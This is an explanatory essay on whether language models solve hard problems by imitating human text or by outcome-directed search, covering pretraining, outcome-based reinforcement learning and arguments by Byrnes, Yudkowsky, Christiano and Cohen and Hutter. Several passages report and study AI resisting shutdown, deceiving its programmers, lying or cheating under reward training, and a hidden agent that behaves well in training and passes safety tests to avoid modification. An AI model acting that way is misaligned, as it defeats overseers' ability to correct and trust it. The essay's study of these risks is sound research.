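# Whether language models solve hard problems by imitating people or by searching for outcomes

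## What imitation and outcome-directed search mean in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict text that people have written, then usually train it further, in part by rewarding correct answers. These models can solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, and researchers disagree about where that ability comes from. Some attribute it to imitation, meaning that the network has learned to produce what a capable person would write in the same context. Others attribute it to outcome-directed search, in which a process generates options, judges them by their results and keeps the ones that lead to the wanted result. The choice between these explanations affects how far one should expect the models to go beyond human knowledge, and how dangerous one should expect them to become.

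### Predicting text and sampling it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to prediction.

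Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so as to lower the loss. At each position in a text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token the author actually wrote next. If the author wrote "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the author wrote "that", it is about 2.53. The loss for a text of N tokens is the average:

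$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A perfect forecast would score zero, but this is impossible on ordinary prose because the writers could often have continued in several ways. The formula doesn't depend on whether the text is true or whether a proof in it works. During this training, the network also always predicts from the author's actual preceding words, so it never has to continue from a bad start of its own.

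A language model generates text by sampling. A program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens: the program replaces each probability p with a number proportional to p^(1/T). At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Setting T = 0.5 is equivalent to squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one, which raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. At T = 0.1 "all" reaches 0.95. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. Temperature never changes which token ranks first, and the adjustment does not depend on what text might follow each token.

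### From the base model to training on results

A base model is a language model that has been through only this first stage, pretraining. It continues documents, which is often a poor way to answer requests. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers correct much of this through instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. Instruction tuning uses the same next-token loss, so it is still imitation, but of more carefully chosen examples.

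Base models are also improving faster than they used to. OpenAI recently published the losses of 13 of its base models on a fixed set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), with Tom Cunningham, calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes most other methods in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits the later reinforcement learning stage with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage. The two statements are compatible,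 because reinforcement learning can teach a skill by drawing out abilities the base model already has, but people dispute how much of the skill is already there.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next forward pass, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Without a chain of thought, the model has to do all the work in the few forward passes that produce the answer.

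In training on human feedback, people judge answers instead of writing them. They compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. As Jurafsky and Martin note, a person can have an opinion about a result without knowing how to produce it, so this method can reward answers that the judge could not have written. But because it selects for what people approve of, it may also reward a persuasive wrong answer.

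Outcome-based reinforcement learning (RLVR in the technical literature, for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards") rewards attempts whose final result passes a check. A verifier does the checking: it might be a proof checker, a test suite for code or a simple comparison with a known answer. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) sets the two training objectives side by side. Pretraining maximizes the log probability of the human text. Outcome-based training maximizes

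$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,V(o, a)\,]$$

which is the expected score that a verifier V gives to the model's own response o when it compares that response with the correct answer a. No human-written solution appears in this formula. A clumsy derivation and an elegant one earn the same reward if both end in the right place. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI used this method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) to train a model, R1-Zero, directly from a base model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Yet every attempt that earned a reward came from a network that had learned to write from human text, which is a large part of why the two accounts are hard to pull apart.

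### Judging a system by the definitions

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes imitation learning as using a record of an expert's behavior to approximate the expert's policy, meaning the expert's rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the "expert" is the people who wrote the training text. The survey adds that, with some exceptions, imitation learners aren't designed to outperform their experts, but this aim doesn't settle whether they can.

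A system carries out outcome-directed search if it generates more than one option, evaluates the options by their actual or predicted results, and keeps those that lead to the wanted result. Alignment researchers often use the term "consequentialism" to mean choosing actions for their expected results. In this sense, the term describes how a system works, not an ethical theory. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes such a system as doing X because it forecasts that X will lead to a preferred outcome Y.

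One rough way to tell imitation from search is to change which actions succeed while leaving the demonstrations the same. If the rules of a game change, a program that searches under the new rules will play differently, while one that imitates old games will keep making the old moves. The test is imperfect because people also adapt to new rules, so a sufficiently good imitator of people would too.

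Success is even weaker evidence of search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching. The paper classifies a system as an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, not by what its behavior achieves. Arbital makes a similar point about a system that has learned to play the video game Pong through rewards. The system may never predict what will happen if the paddle moves, and may just repeat responses that training selected because they won.

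Search is also different from having a lasting goal. A chess engine is a clear case of outcome-directed search, since it examines huge numbers of move sequences and picks its moves by where they lead. But it ranks only positions on the board, so outcomes outside the game, including whether anyone switches it off, play no part in its calculations. A system can also have a lasting goal without searching. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes selection, which tries out options and filters them, from control, which steers along a single path. A thermostat can hold a room at a target temperature for years without comparing any options. So evidence that a language model searches while solving a problem is not by itself evidence that it pursues any goal after the problem is over.

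### Five places where selection can occur

Selection by outcome can take place in the people who wrote the training text, in training that rewards results, within a forward pass, across the steps of a chain of thought, and in a program around the model that samples answers and checks them. One problem from *DeepSeek-R1* can serve to illustrate all of these. For a number a greater than 1, the task is to find the sum of the real solutions of

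$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x$$

The obvious approach is to square both sides, rearrange and square again, which gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0. This equation has four real roots that add up to zero, but squaring introduced some of them, so a solver who doesn't check for false solutions answers 0. A neater approach is to set y = √(a + x), so that y² = a + x and x² = a − y. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (y − x)(y + x) = y + x, and since y + x is positive, y = x + 1. Substituting this into x² = a − y gives x² + x + 1 − a = 0. Since x equals a square root, it cannot be negative, so the only solution is x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. For a = 3 this gives x = 1, which matches √(3 − √4) = 1.

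Someone who meets a problem like this for the first time may well square twice, get stuck in the quartic and back out before finding the substitution. Textbooks mostly print the route that worked. A base model that has learned from such pages can write "let y = √(a + x)" in its first line without comparing alternatives. A person did that search, possibly long before anyone built the model.

Reward-based training explicitly selects for attempts that earn more reward. DeepSeek-AI's procedure draws 16 attempts at each question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 reach the right formula and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. Each success then scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and the update makes the successful texts more probable and the failures less probable. If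 all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the correctness reward. R1-Zero went through 10,400 training steps with 512 attempts each, or roughly 5.3 million attempts. After such training, a model may open with the substitution because attempts that opened that way tended to succeed, and like the Pong player, it need not look ahead to do so.

It is harder to say what happens within a forward pass. When the text has reached √(a + x) = a − x², the network must produce the next token. It could internally represent two continuations, squaring again and substituting, estimate where each leads, and favor the first token of the better one. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a neural network could run such a planning algorithm. The network could also respond to the appearance of nested roots with a learned habit. Both processes would produce the same text, so they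 can be distinguished only by evidence from inside the network, such as evidence of latent planning, where a representation of a later word shapes the text before it.

A chain of thought leaves a visible record. An intermediate version of R1-Zero squared twice on this problem, arrived at the quartic, and later wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. The text contains an attempt, a criticism of it and a return to an earlier point, which looks much like search. But people also write "wait" when they rethink, and a model can reproduce that wording without reconsidering anything. By the definition, this is search only if the verdict on the first attempt affects what the model does next.

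The last possibility needs no insight into the network, because a programmer writes the selection step. A program can sample many answers from the model, substitute numbers for a, and discard every formula that fails. The search finds whatever passes this check, which can differ from what the programmer intended. For example, testing only a = 3 would let through the wrong formula a − 2, which also equals 1 when a = 3.

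Some programs of this kind select without judging outcomes. DeepSeek-AI raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME from 77.9% to 86.7% by taking the most common of several answers, without testing whether that answer was right. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, built a sampler that repeatedly rewrites part of a base model's answer and tends to keep versions that have a higher overall probability under that model. An adapted version of their example shows how this differs from lowering the temperature. Suppose the possible texts are "ab" with probability 0.44, and "ba" and "bb" with 0.28 each. At T = 0.5, token-by-token sampling favors starting with "b", since 0.56² is greater than 0.44². Squaring the probabilities of whole texts favors starting with "a", since 0.44² is greater than 0.28² + 0.28². The sampler takes account of what can follow a first token, but it favors probable texts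 rather than correct results, so by the definition above it is search but not outcome-directed search.

The question "imitation or search?" can therefore have several answers for one system. If a base model is asked for a solution once, the only selection by outcome we can be sure of happened among the people it learned from. If a program draws ten thousand answers from the same model and tests them all, the whole system is doing an outcome-directed search, even though the model produces each answer by imitation. A model with reward-based training that answers immediately, without a chain of thought, was shaped partly by selection by outcome, but that selection ended when training did. Scott Alexander warns against confusing such levels in his essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person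 doing a sum is thinking about neither. Similarly, a network that learned by predicting tokens may compute its predictions by almost any method, including search.

### Why alignment researchers ask

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Some researchers hold that its hardest problems begin with outcome-directed thinking, or consequentialism. According to Arbital, AI systems come to resist shutdown and deceive their programmers through some degree of consequentialism combined with some understanding of the relevant domain. Both behaviors help achieve many different goals, so a system that searches for whatever works may find them even if nobody built them in. A highly capable system that only imitated people would then be either a counterexample to the idea that great capability brings these dangers or, as Steven Byrnes argues in *Why we should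 expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a temporary exception.

Some proposals for safer AI rely on imitation so that a system copies a human's behavior as closely as possible instead of choosing actions for their consequences. Arbital raises the difficulty that people plan, so a system that accurately imitates a person who is planning must represent that planning internally.

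## The argument that language models get their abilities from imitating people

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, argues in detail that language models get their abilities from imitation. He made the argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and returned to it in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He starts from the fact that almost every possible string of tokens is useless, so when a model outputs a valid proof or a program that runs, chance isn't a credible explanation. Something must have selected the useful string, and Byrnes asks what selected it.

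The pseudonymous writer tailcalled had asked the same question in *Where do you get your capabilities from?* (2023). Some subtasks recur in the world, so a capable AI must contain solutions to them, and some process must have put the solutions there. Programmers can write them by hand. A system can search for actions that lead to a desired outcome, copy people, who already do useful things, or learn from people's ratings. It can also learn to predict recordings of the world, which teaches it how things behave but gives it no skilled behavior to copy. Ultimately, tailcalled traces all of these methods to consequentialism, in a sense broad enough to include evolution. People mostly act for the sake of results, so a system that copies them benefits from the searching they have already done.

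Byrnes narrows the list to consequentialism and imitation, which he thinks are the only two that work in practice for running an innovative company for years or inventing a new science. In 2025 he attributed 99% of a language model's skilled output to imitation and the other 1% to post-training, meaning all the training after pretraining.

Byrnes stresses how direct this copying is. During pretraining, training on text where the next letter is "a" makes the model more likely to output "a" in the same context. Nothing like this happens in a human brain. Someone who expects to hear a word is predicting a sound, but saying the word takes commands to the larynx, and no simple rule converts one into the other. People do copy each other, but Byrnes says they do it because they want to, a motive that a base model doesn't need. A teenager may take up skateboarding because an admired friend does it,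 and avoid it if someone they despise does.

Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, gave a related account. Earlier writers on alignment had mostly imagined AIs as agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out orders or oracles that answer questions. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, janus argued that language models are none of these. On this view, a base model is more like a set of physical laws. Given an opening scene, it generates a possible continuation one token at a time. The characters may have goals and make plans, but the model will continue a story in which the villain fails as readily as one in which the villain wins. Pretraining also compares each prediction with a fixed text, so it doesn't reward the model for steering events towards text that is easier to predict.

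Both writers hold that pretraining does not select outputs for their consequences, but they differ over what the model copies. According to janus, "imitating people" is too narrow a description, because most prompts never occurred in the training text and the model can still continue them sensibly. It must therefore have learned rules general enough to cover people and situations that never existed.

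### Counting the improbability in bits

Byrnes supports his 99% with an example he calls somewhat made up. Suppose someone asks a model for a difficult proof. With random weights, the model might give a correct one with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. That probability might rise to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human feedback, and 30% after outcome-based training.

To compare these steps, one can count in bits, where each doubling of the probability is one bit. Pretraining then supplies

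$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}} = 47\,\log_2 10 \approx 156 \text{ bits}$$

Feedback training multiplies the probability by 10, which adds 3.3 bits, and outcome-based training multiplies it by 30, which adds 4.9 bits. Pretraining accounts for about 95% of the 164-bit total. That is somewhat less than 99%, but it fits Byrnes's description of post-training as favoring some of the model's existing patterns over others.

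But most of the 156 bits are needed for spelling, grammar, notation and staying on the subject, and a fluent but wrong proof needs nearly all of them too. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a network that spreads its probability evenly gives each token a chance of 10⁻⁵, so any particular text of just ten tokens has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. A particular proof of 500 tokens has a probability of 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰. Many different texts could prove the same theorem, which raises the total probability, but it stays far below 10⁻⁵⁰. With a starting point that low, pretraining's share rises to about 99.9%, even though the idea in the proof is no harder than before.

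The answer is very different if we start counting from a model that always writes a competent-looking attempt and is right one time in a thousand. That model is 10 bits short of certainty, and in Byrnes's example the two later stages supply 8.2 of those bits. This count probably gives pretraining too little credit, because pretraining also teaches a model a good deal about which steps are valid, and a model that had learned only the style of proofs might be right far less often than one time in a thousand. But we can't work out from the example how much of the 156 bits is mathematics and how much is English.

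The result also depends on the problem. Suppose that the base model would solve a harder one only once in 10¹² tries, that feedback training makes no difference, and that outcome-based training again brings the model to 30%:

| Stage | Chance in Byrnes's example | Gain in bits | Chance on the harder problem | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 | 10⁻¹² | 126.2 |
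| Human feedback | 1% | 3.3 | 10⁻¹² | 0 |
| Outcome-based training | 30% | 4.9 | 30% | 38.1 |

The last stage now supplies 23% of the bits, and it would have to work differently. At a success rate of 1%, about one in seven batches of 16 attempts contains a correct proof that training can reinforce. At a rate of 10⁻¹², even the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek-AI's run would almost certainly contain none. The model would have to learn the skill on easier problems and apply it to harder ones, which seems much more like gaining an ability than favoring one it already had. Because the figures in this example are invented, finding out how often this happens would take experiments.

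Byrnes's second reason doesn't depend on the invented figures. As he understands it, post-training changes the weights much less than pretraining does. Feedback training uses far less computing power and often includes a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model, while outcome-based training uses most of its computing power to generate attempts and makes relatively few updates. This is decent evidence that the later stages build on what the model learned in pretraining, but weaker evidence about ability, since a small change in weights can change behavior a lot, as it does in instruction tuning.

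### Objections and replies

Text also contains regularities that no writer intended. janus gives the year in a timestamp as an example, and a table of tide heights would be another. A model that predicts the table well has learned something about tides. Networks that learn to predict protein sequences have no person to imitate. A defender can reply, using tailcalled's broad definition, that proteins come from evolution, which also keeps what works, but this gives up the claim that people are the source, and it doesn't help with tides. The objection seems right for knowledge of the world but weaker for proofs and programs, where people made most of the examples on purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues further that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Byrnes replies that Yudkowsky has not fully understood how directly a base model turns predictions into behavior.

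Another objection is that the training signal doesn't determine what the network computes. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents quantities, such as the number of characters already in the line, as positions along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares these quantities by rotating the curves. The people who produced the line breaks surely didn't use this method.

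The same goes for planning. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, shares Arbital's view that a good imitator of people who plan must itself contain something like their planning. If so, the network learned through imitation an ability that works by search. Byrnes can accept this. He says that language models clearly capture deep knowledge and that he is not one of the people who call them "stochastic parrots". His claim is about where the behavior came from, which makes it easier to defend but also means that the 99% figure could be correct even if a model searches every time it solves a problem.

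Several readers asked Byrnes how he knows that there are only two explanations. He grants that ordinary programming can also produce impressive feats, but doubts that it leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He says that if there were another promising approach, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is a reasonable guess about the field, but it doesn't rule out other approaches. One reader suggested letting a model think for a long time and then training it on the best of what it wrote. Byrnes expects the model to train on its own mistakes as well, and to get worse as they pile up. Another reader pointed out that people learn a lot from random surprises, which is neither copying nor pursuing a goal. Combinations of the two explanations may matter more than a third one, because a model can learn from people how to write proofs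 and then learn from a proof checker which of its habits work.

Readers also objected that developers increasingly rely on outcome-based training. Byrnes had written in 2025 that his rule of thumb might fail if this training grew enough, and that people should then worry more about deception. In 2026 he still attributed almost all of the models' ability to pretraining, citing several studies, including Karan and Du's. He distinguishes how much computing power the training uses from how much it changes the model. The distinction is sound, because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, however much text the model wrote. Outcome-based training could therefore use most of the computing power and still leave most of the model's behavior as pretraining shaped it.

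Byrnes has also said what would count against his view. A reader asked whether he would change his mind if models were still not ruthless once reinforcement learning dominated their training. He replied that he would "definitely" feel confused if a company skipped pretraining and got a model that wasn't ruthless. He would "probably" feel confused if a model still wasn't ruthless after so much outcome-based training that its chain of thought was no longer in any recognizable language, and "maybe" if trained models regularly produced results to which the base model gives a probability like 10⁻¹⁰⁰, however cleverly one samples from it. Going from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 30% would take about 330 bits, compared with 5 bits in his example. A gain of 38 bits is far below that threshold, but would already be hard to describe as favoring existing patterns.

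### What the argument implies about safety

Byrnes cares where a model's abilities come from because he thinks its dispositions come from the same source. He divides a base model's behavior into three kinds: nice behavior that stays nice when circumstances change, nice behavior that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and everything else, such as incoherence and grumpiness. He argues that human text contains much more of the first kind than the second. Human feedback selects for behavior that looks nice, so it removes most of the incoherence and grumpiness, but raters can't distinguish the two kinds of niceness, so their ratio doesn't change. Outcome-based training selects for success by any means, so Byrnes expects it to increase the treacherous share. His evidence is thin and consists partly of users' reports that the reasoning models of early 2025 lied and cheated more than their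 predecessors. He adds that some early training environments had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, which developers could presumably fix.

He concludes from this that superintelligence will come about in one of two ways. In the first, language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation and never get far beyond what people have written, so superintelligence comes from another kind of AI. In the second, someone finds a way to take language models far beyond human data, which he thinks would require the full power of consequentialism. He considers the first more likely, but both lead to a system that gets its abilities from searching for results, and he expects such a system to be ruthless unless somebody finds a way to prevent it. An algorithm that looks for whatever maximizes an objective tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

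This depends on two disputed premises. The first is that imitation can't go far beyond its examples, which Byrnes bases on a further argument about how a system could keep learning for centuries without human input. The second is that consequentialism brings ruthlessness. Humans are an obvious counterexample, since they plan for results and most aren't ruthless. Byrnes answers that evolution gave people social instincts, and that something similar is probably possible for AI but nobody knows how to build it. Some of his readers think a language model could keep the human-like character it got from pretraining while it becomes better at pursuing results, especially if developers continue to train that character. Classifying such a system as either an imitator or a consequentialist explains little about it. Settling the matter would require knowing how much selection for results it takes to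 erode a decent character, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even an advanced AI would very likely not cause human extinction if it only imitated humans. The essay, by Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind, was circulating by April 2024 and later appeared in *AI Magazine*. Cohen and Hutter reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation on both counts, whereas training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from a person.

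In a discussion of Cohen and Hutter on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett objected that the reason no human has gained total control is that none has been able to. So we have no data on what people would do with such power, and he thinks some would certainly use it to rule over everyone else. Barnett agrees that imitators are probably safe, but only because he doubts they would become that powerful. Geoffrey Miller added that some people want humanity to die out, so it matters whom the system imitates. Barnett's objection seems to refute the first half of the argument. The second half mostly holds, since few people want everyone dead, but it doesn't rule out a permanent dictatorship.

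The rest of the essay responds to six stories about how an imitator could go wrong. In most of them, some part of the system takes control of the whole. Krueger had suggested that "achieve X" is a simpler idea than "achieve X the way a person would", so a learner might learn the first and pursue X by extreme means. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to fit all of its data, and that no human in the data took over the world to make sure of achieving something.

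Yudkowsky worries that a system able to simulate a person's planning must contain a planner, which might discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planner only outputs a plan. If it works out which emails to send to get some computers built, the result is only values in memory until something sends the emails, and they see no reason why an imitator would contain a part that sends them.

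They also consider a version of an argument by Hubinger and colleagues, in which a hidden agent inside the network imitates people well during training to avoid being changed, then pursues its own goals later. They reply that such a network would still need a part that works out what a person would do, and the agent's only useful job would be to approve that part's output. A constant could do this equally well, so training should gradually remove the agent. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive.

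They conclude that regulators can treat imitators more lightly than agents that plan over the long term. Today's commercial models fall in between, because their developers also train them with rewards. A common safeguard is to penalize the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, show that this safeguard is unreliable when the base model is a predictor that uses Bayes's rule. If the base model gives a harmful course of action a probability of one in a million, a model that always takes it receives a penalty of only about 20 bits, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

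There are at least five ways in which a system built on text prediction could come to behave as if it had a goal:

- The model imitates somebody who has one.
- A user has the model fill in the action that came before a desired result, for example by completing the sentence "Sales doubled in June, because in May the company...".
- The network learns to plan because planning improves its predictions, perhaps by helping it decide what to spend its limited computation on, and the planning then carries over to other things.
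- Developers use reinforcement learning to train the model towards a goal.
- A program asks the model to predict the results of many possible actions and picks the action with the best prediction.

Imitating a person with a goal isn't very dangerous if the person is decent. Filling in actions, training with rewards and choosing among predicted results all select for outcomes. They carry the usual risks of outcome-directed search even if pretraining uses almost all of the computing power, and people have a reason to use them whenever they achieve more than imitation does. So even if Byrnes is right that nearly all of a model's ability comes from people, the rest could determine what that ability is used for. Planning that arises from prediction itself is the most speculative of these five, but it could be the hardest to detect. A network with some other goal might keep predicting accurately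 because this served its goal, and it could do well on safety tests for the same reason.

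## Whether predicting human text is limited to human ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that learning from people doesn't limit a model to their level of ability, because predicting what people write can be harder than writing it. Steven Byrnes argues that there is a different limit, because a model can learn what people know by imitating them, but not how to keep learning as they do. Both could be right, since Yudkowsky's argument is about what training rewards and Byrnes's is about what a finished network can do.

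### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer only had to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model reads 8633 first, so it has to factor that number to predict what follows. If the primes have several hundred digits, a computer can still write the line in an instant, but there is no publicly known practical way to predict the factors. Listing the factors first would remove this difficulty, because the model could then predict the product by multiplying.

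Much ordinary text is harder to predict than to write. Researchers write the results section of a paper after seeing the results, and reporters write a news story after the events, but a model predicting either text has to forecast what happened. Predicting which spelling mistakes someone will make requires knowing that person well, though making them takes no skill. People may also work for hours on a verse that the model has to predict with one forward pass per token.

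Yudkowsky concludes that the prediction task isn't limited to human ability, even if people wrote every word of the text. He also concludes that a network trained on a task different from being human, and harder, would probably not end up thinking as humans do. The first conclusion is hard to dispute, and Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who wrote a long critical comment on Yudkowsky's post, accepts it but objects to the reasoning behind the second.

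### People and models at the same task

Models passed people at next-token prediction years ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read passages from the web and guess each next token, seeing the right answer after every guess. The players were right 29% of the time over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same data. A model with 125 million weights, about 1,400 times fewer than GPT-3, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

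Some of this gap exists because people are unfamiliar with the way models split text into tokens. The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words.

Guessing the top token tests only part of what models learn to do, which is to assign a probability to every possible next token. A person can't do this for 50,000 tokens, so in a second experiment players saw two candidates, the real next token and one produced by the small model GPT-2, and said how likely each was. An answer of 80% means the player considers one token four times as likely as the other, and many such ratios can be used to estimate the probability people give to the right token. People again did worse than GPT-2. This result is less certain because the experiment used only 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and people who are bad at stating probabilities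 score worse under this method.

GPT-2 was already superhuman at its training task when it could barely keep a story coherent for a page. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People test whether a model knows that the next word is "Kenya", but the loss counts the word "rainy" just as much. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better than people partly because they store more general knowledge than any person, and that a good predictor can still be a poor planner. Surpassing people at prediction therefore doesn't guarantee surpassing them at mathematics or science, which is the limit that matters here.

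### What training finds

Training can stop far below the best possible performance even when the task has no ceiling. Suppose that one token in ten million is a digit of a huge prime factor, and that the model guesses these digits at random. Each guess has a loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Learning to factor would remove this loss but lower the average over all tokens by only 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. Reducing the loss by 0.001 on a kind of token that makes up 1% of the text lowers the average by 10⁻⁵, over 40 times as much. A network with limited capacity can therefore lower its average loss more by using that capacity on the common tokens.

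Factoring is also hard to learn through the small weight changes made in training. A model could easily learn that large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which cuts its loss on the last digit from 2.3 to 1.4 nats. But a model that had learned half of a factoring algorithm would predict the remaining digits no better than one that had learned none of it, so reducing the loss would not guide training toward the full algorithm. A forward pass also performs a fixed amount of computation, which is far too little for any known method of factoring numbers this large.

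Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, also argues in another comment on Yudkowsky's post that we can learn little about a system from how hard its task is to do perfectly if the system is nowhere near perfect. He imagines a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is in one sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games isn't impressive, since random play does as well. Kulveit similarly points out that people try to predict lottery numbers, and nobody concludes from this that they have superhuman minds.

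Kulveit mainly objects to the comparison with being human. He says human brains also work partly by predicting what the senses will register next, and that this task is as open-ended as predicting the internet. For example, a friend of his helped analyze the particle collisions that revealed the Higgs boson, which required a mental model of a very large number of collisions and of the detectors that recorded them. If both tasks are unlimited, we can't use their difficulty to predict how the two systems will differ. The differences depend on how each system uses its limited resources. Often the most efficient way to predict a person's systematic errors is to reproduce the thinking that leads to them, while random errors aren't worth much effort. So a network might think like a person in some respects and very differently in others.

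Yudkowsky answered that he was arguing against people who say that a model trained to imitate human text can't surpass the ability shown in that text. In later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader objected that the title claims models aren't imitators, while the post shows only that their training task is prediction. Another defended the post as a claim about incentives: the loss keeps rewarding improvements after a model has reached human level. Yudkowsky confirmed a reading along these lines. The argument is sound on that reading, but it doesn't show that networks think in an alien way, or how far past human level training will take them.

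Christiano also distinguishes between a model that does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say and one that does it *via* predicting what a person would say. One test is to have the model predict the outcome of a news story directly, and then predict the words of someone reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from copying steps of human thought, which lead it to correct conclusions for the same reason they lead people to them. Christiano thinks each method is better in some respects. A sufficiently powerful predictor would not need to copy anyone's steps, but he expects AI to transform the world well before that point. The large gains from written reasoning since 2023 fit the "via" explanation, although rewards for correct answers have also shaped much of that reasoning.

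### Whether a model can learn by imitation how to learn

Byrnes's argument, published in 2026, concerns continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current models lack this ability, so if a user explains something in one conversation, the model normally has no memory of it in the next. Developers often treat this as a storage problem and give the model a longer context or a file of notes. Byrnes thinks this misses the important part. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, changed its weights over millions of games until it understood positions it had not understood at the start. Similarly, no set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a world expert without 20 years of learning.

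Suppose that a program learns to play the video game Breakout by trial and error. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is trained to predict the program's moves at each stage, from its first attempts to its millionth round of training. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Would it keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the original program would, and find strategies that were not in its training data?

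Byrnes argues that a transformer with frozen weights can't, in practice, imitate a program that learns by changing its weights over millions of steps. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could, because it could consider every possible program and discover the learning program itself. A real transformer can only find what its forward pass can compute. It would have to reproduce everything the learning program does through weight changes in its own activations, the temporary numbers inside the network. The practical way to get the result of such a learning process is to run it, and then the improvement comes from that process, not from imitation.

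Byrnes applies this to people as well. A language model can imitate a man both before and after he spends a month learning introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics, because people who know the subject and people who don't have both written plenty of text. But Byrnes says the model can't imitate the change in between, at least not in a way that would carry over to someone who spends years building a field that doesn't exist yet.

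The difference would show over long periods. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes imagines sealing a country of human geniuses in one, with a virtual world to live in, for the equivalent of 100 years, then opening it to find new sciences and schools of philosophy. He doesn't believe that language models with fixed weights could produce this, however long their context. One reader objected that people need data too, and that babies sealed in a box would never learn to talk. This is true, but it applies less to mathematics, where people have made a great deal of progress with little more than thought and paper.

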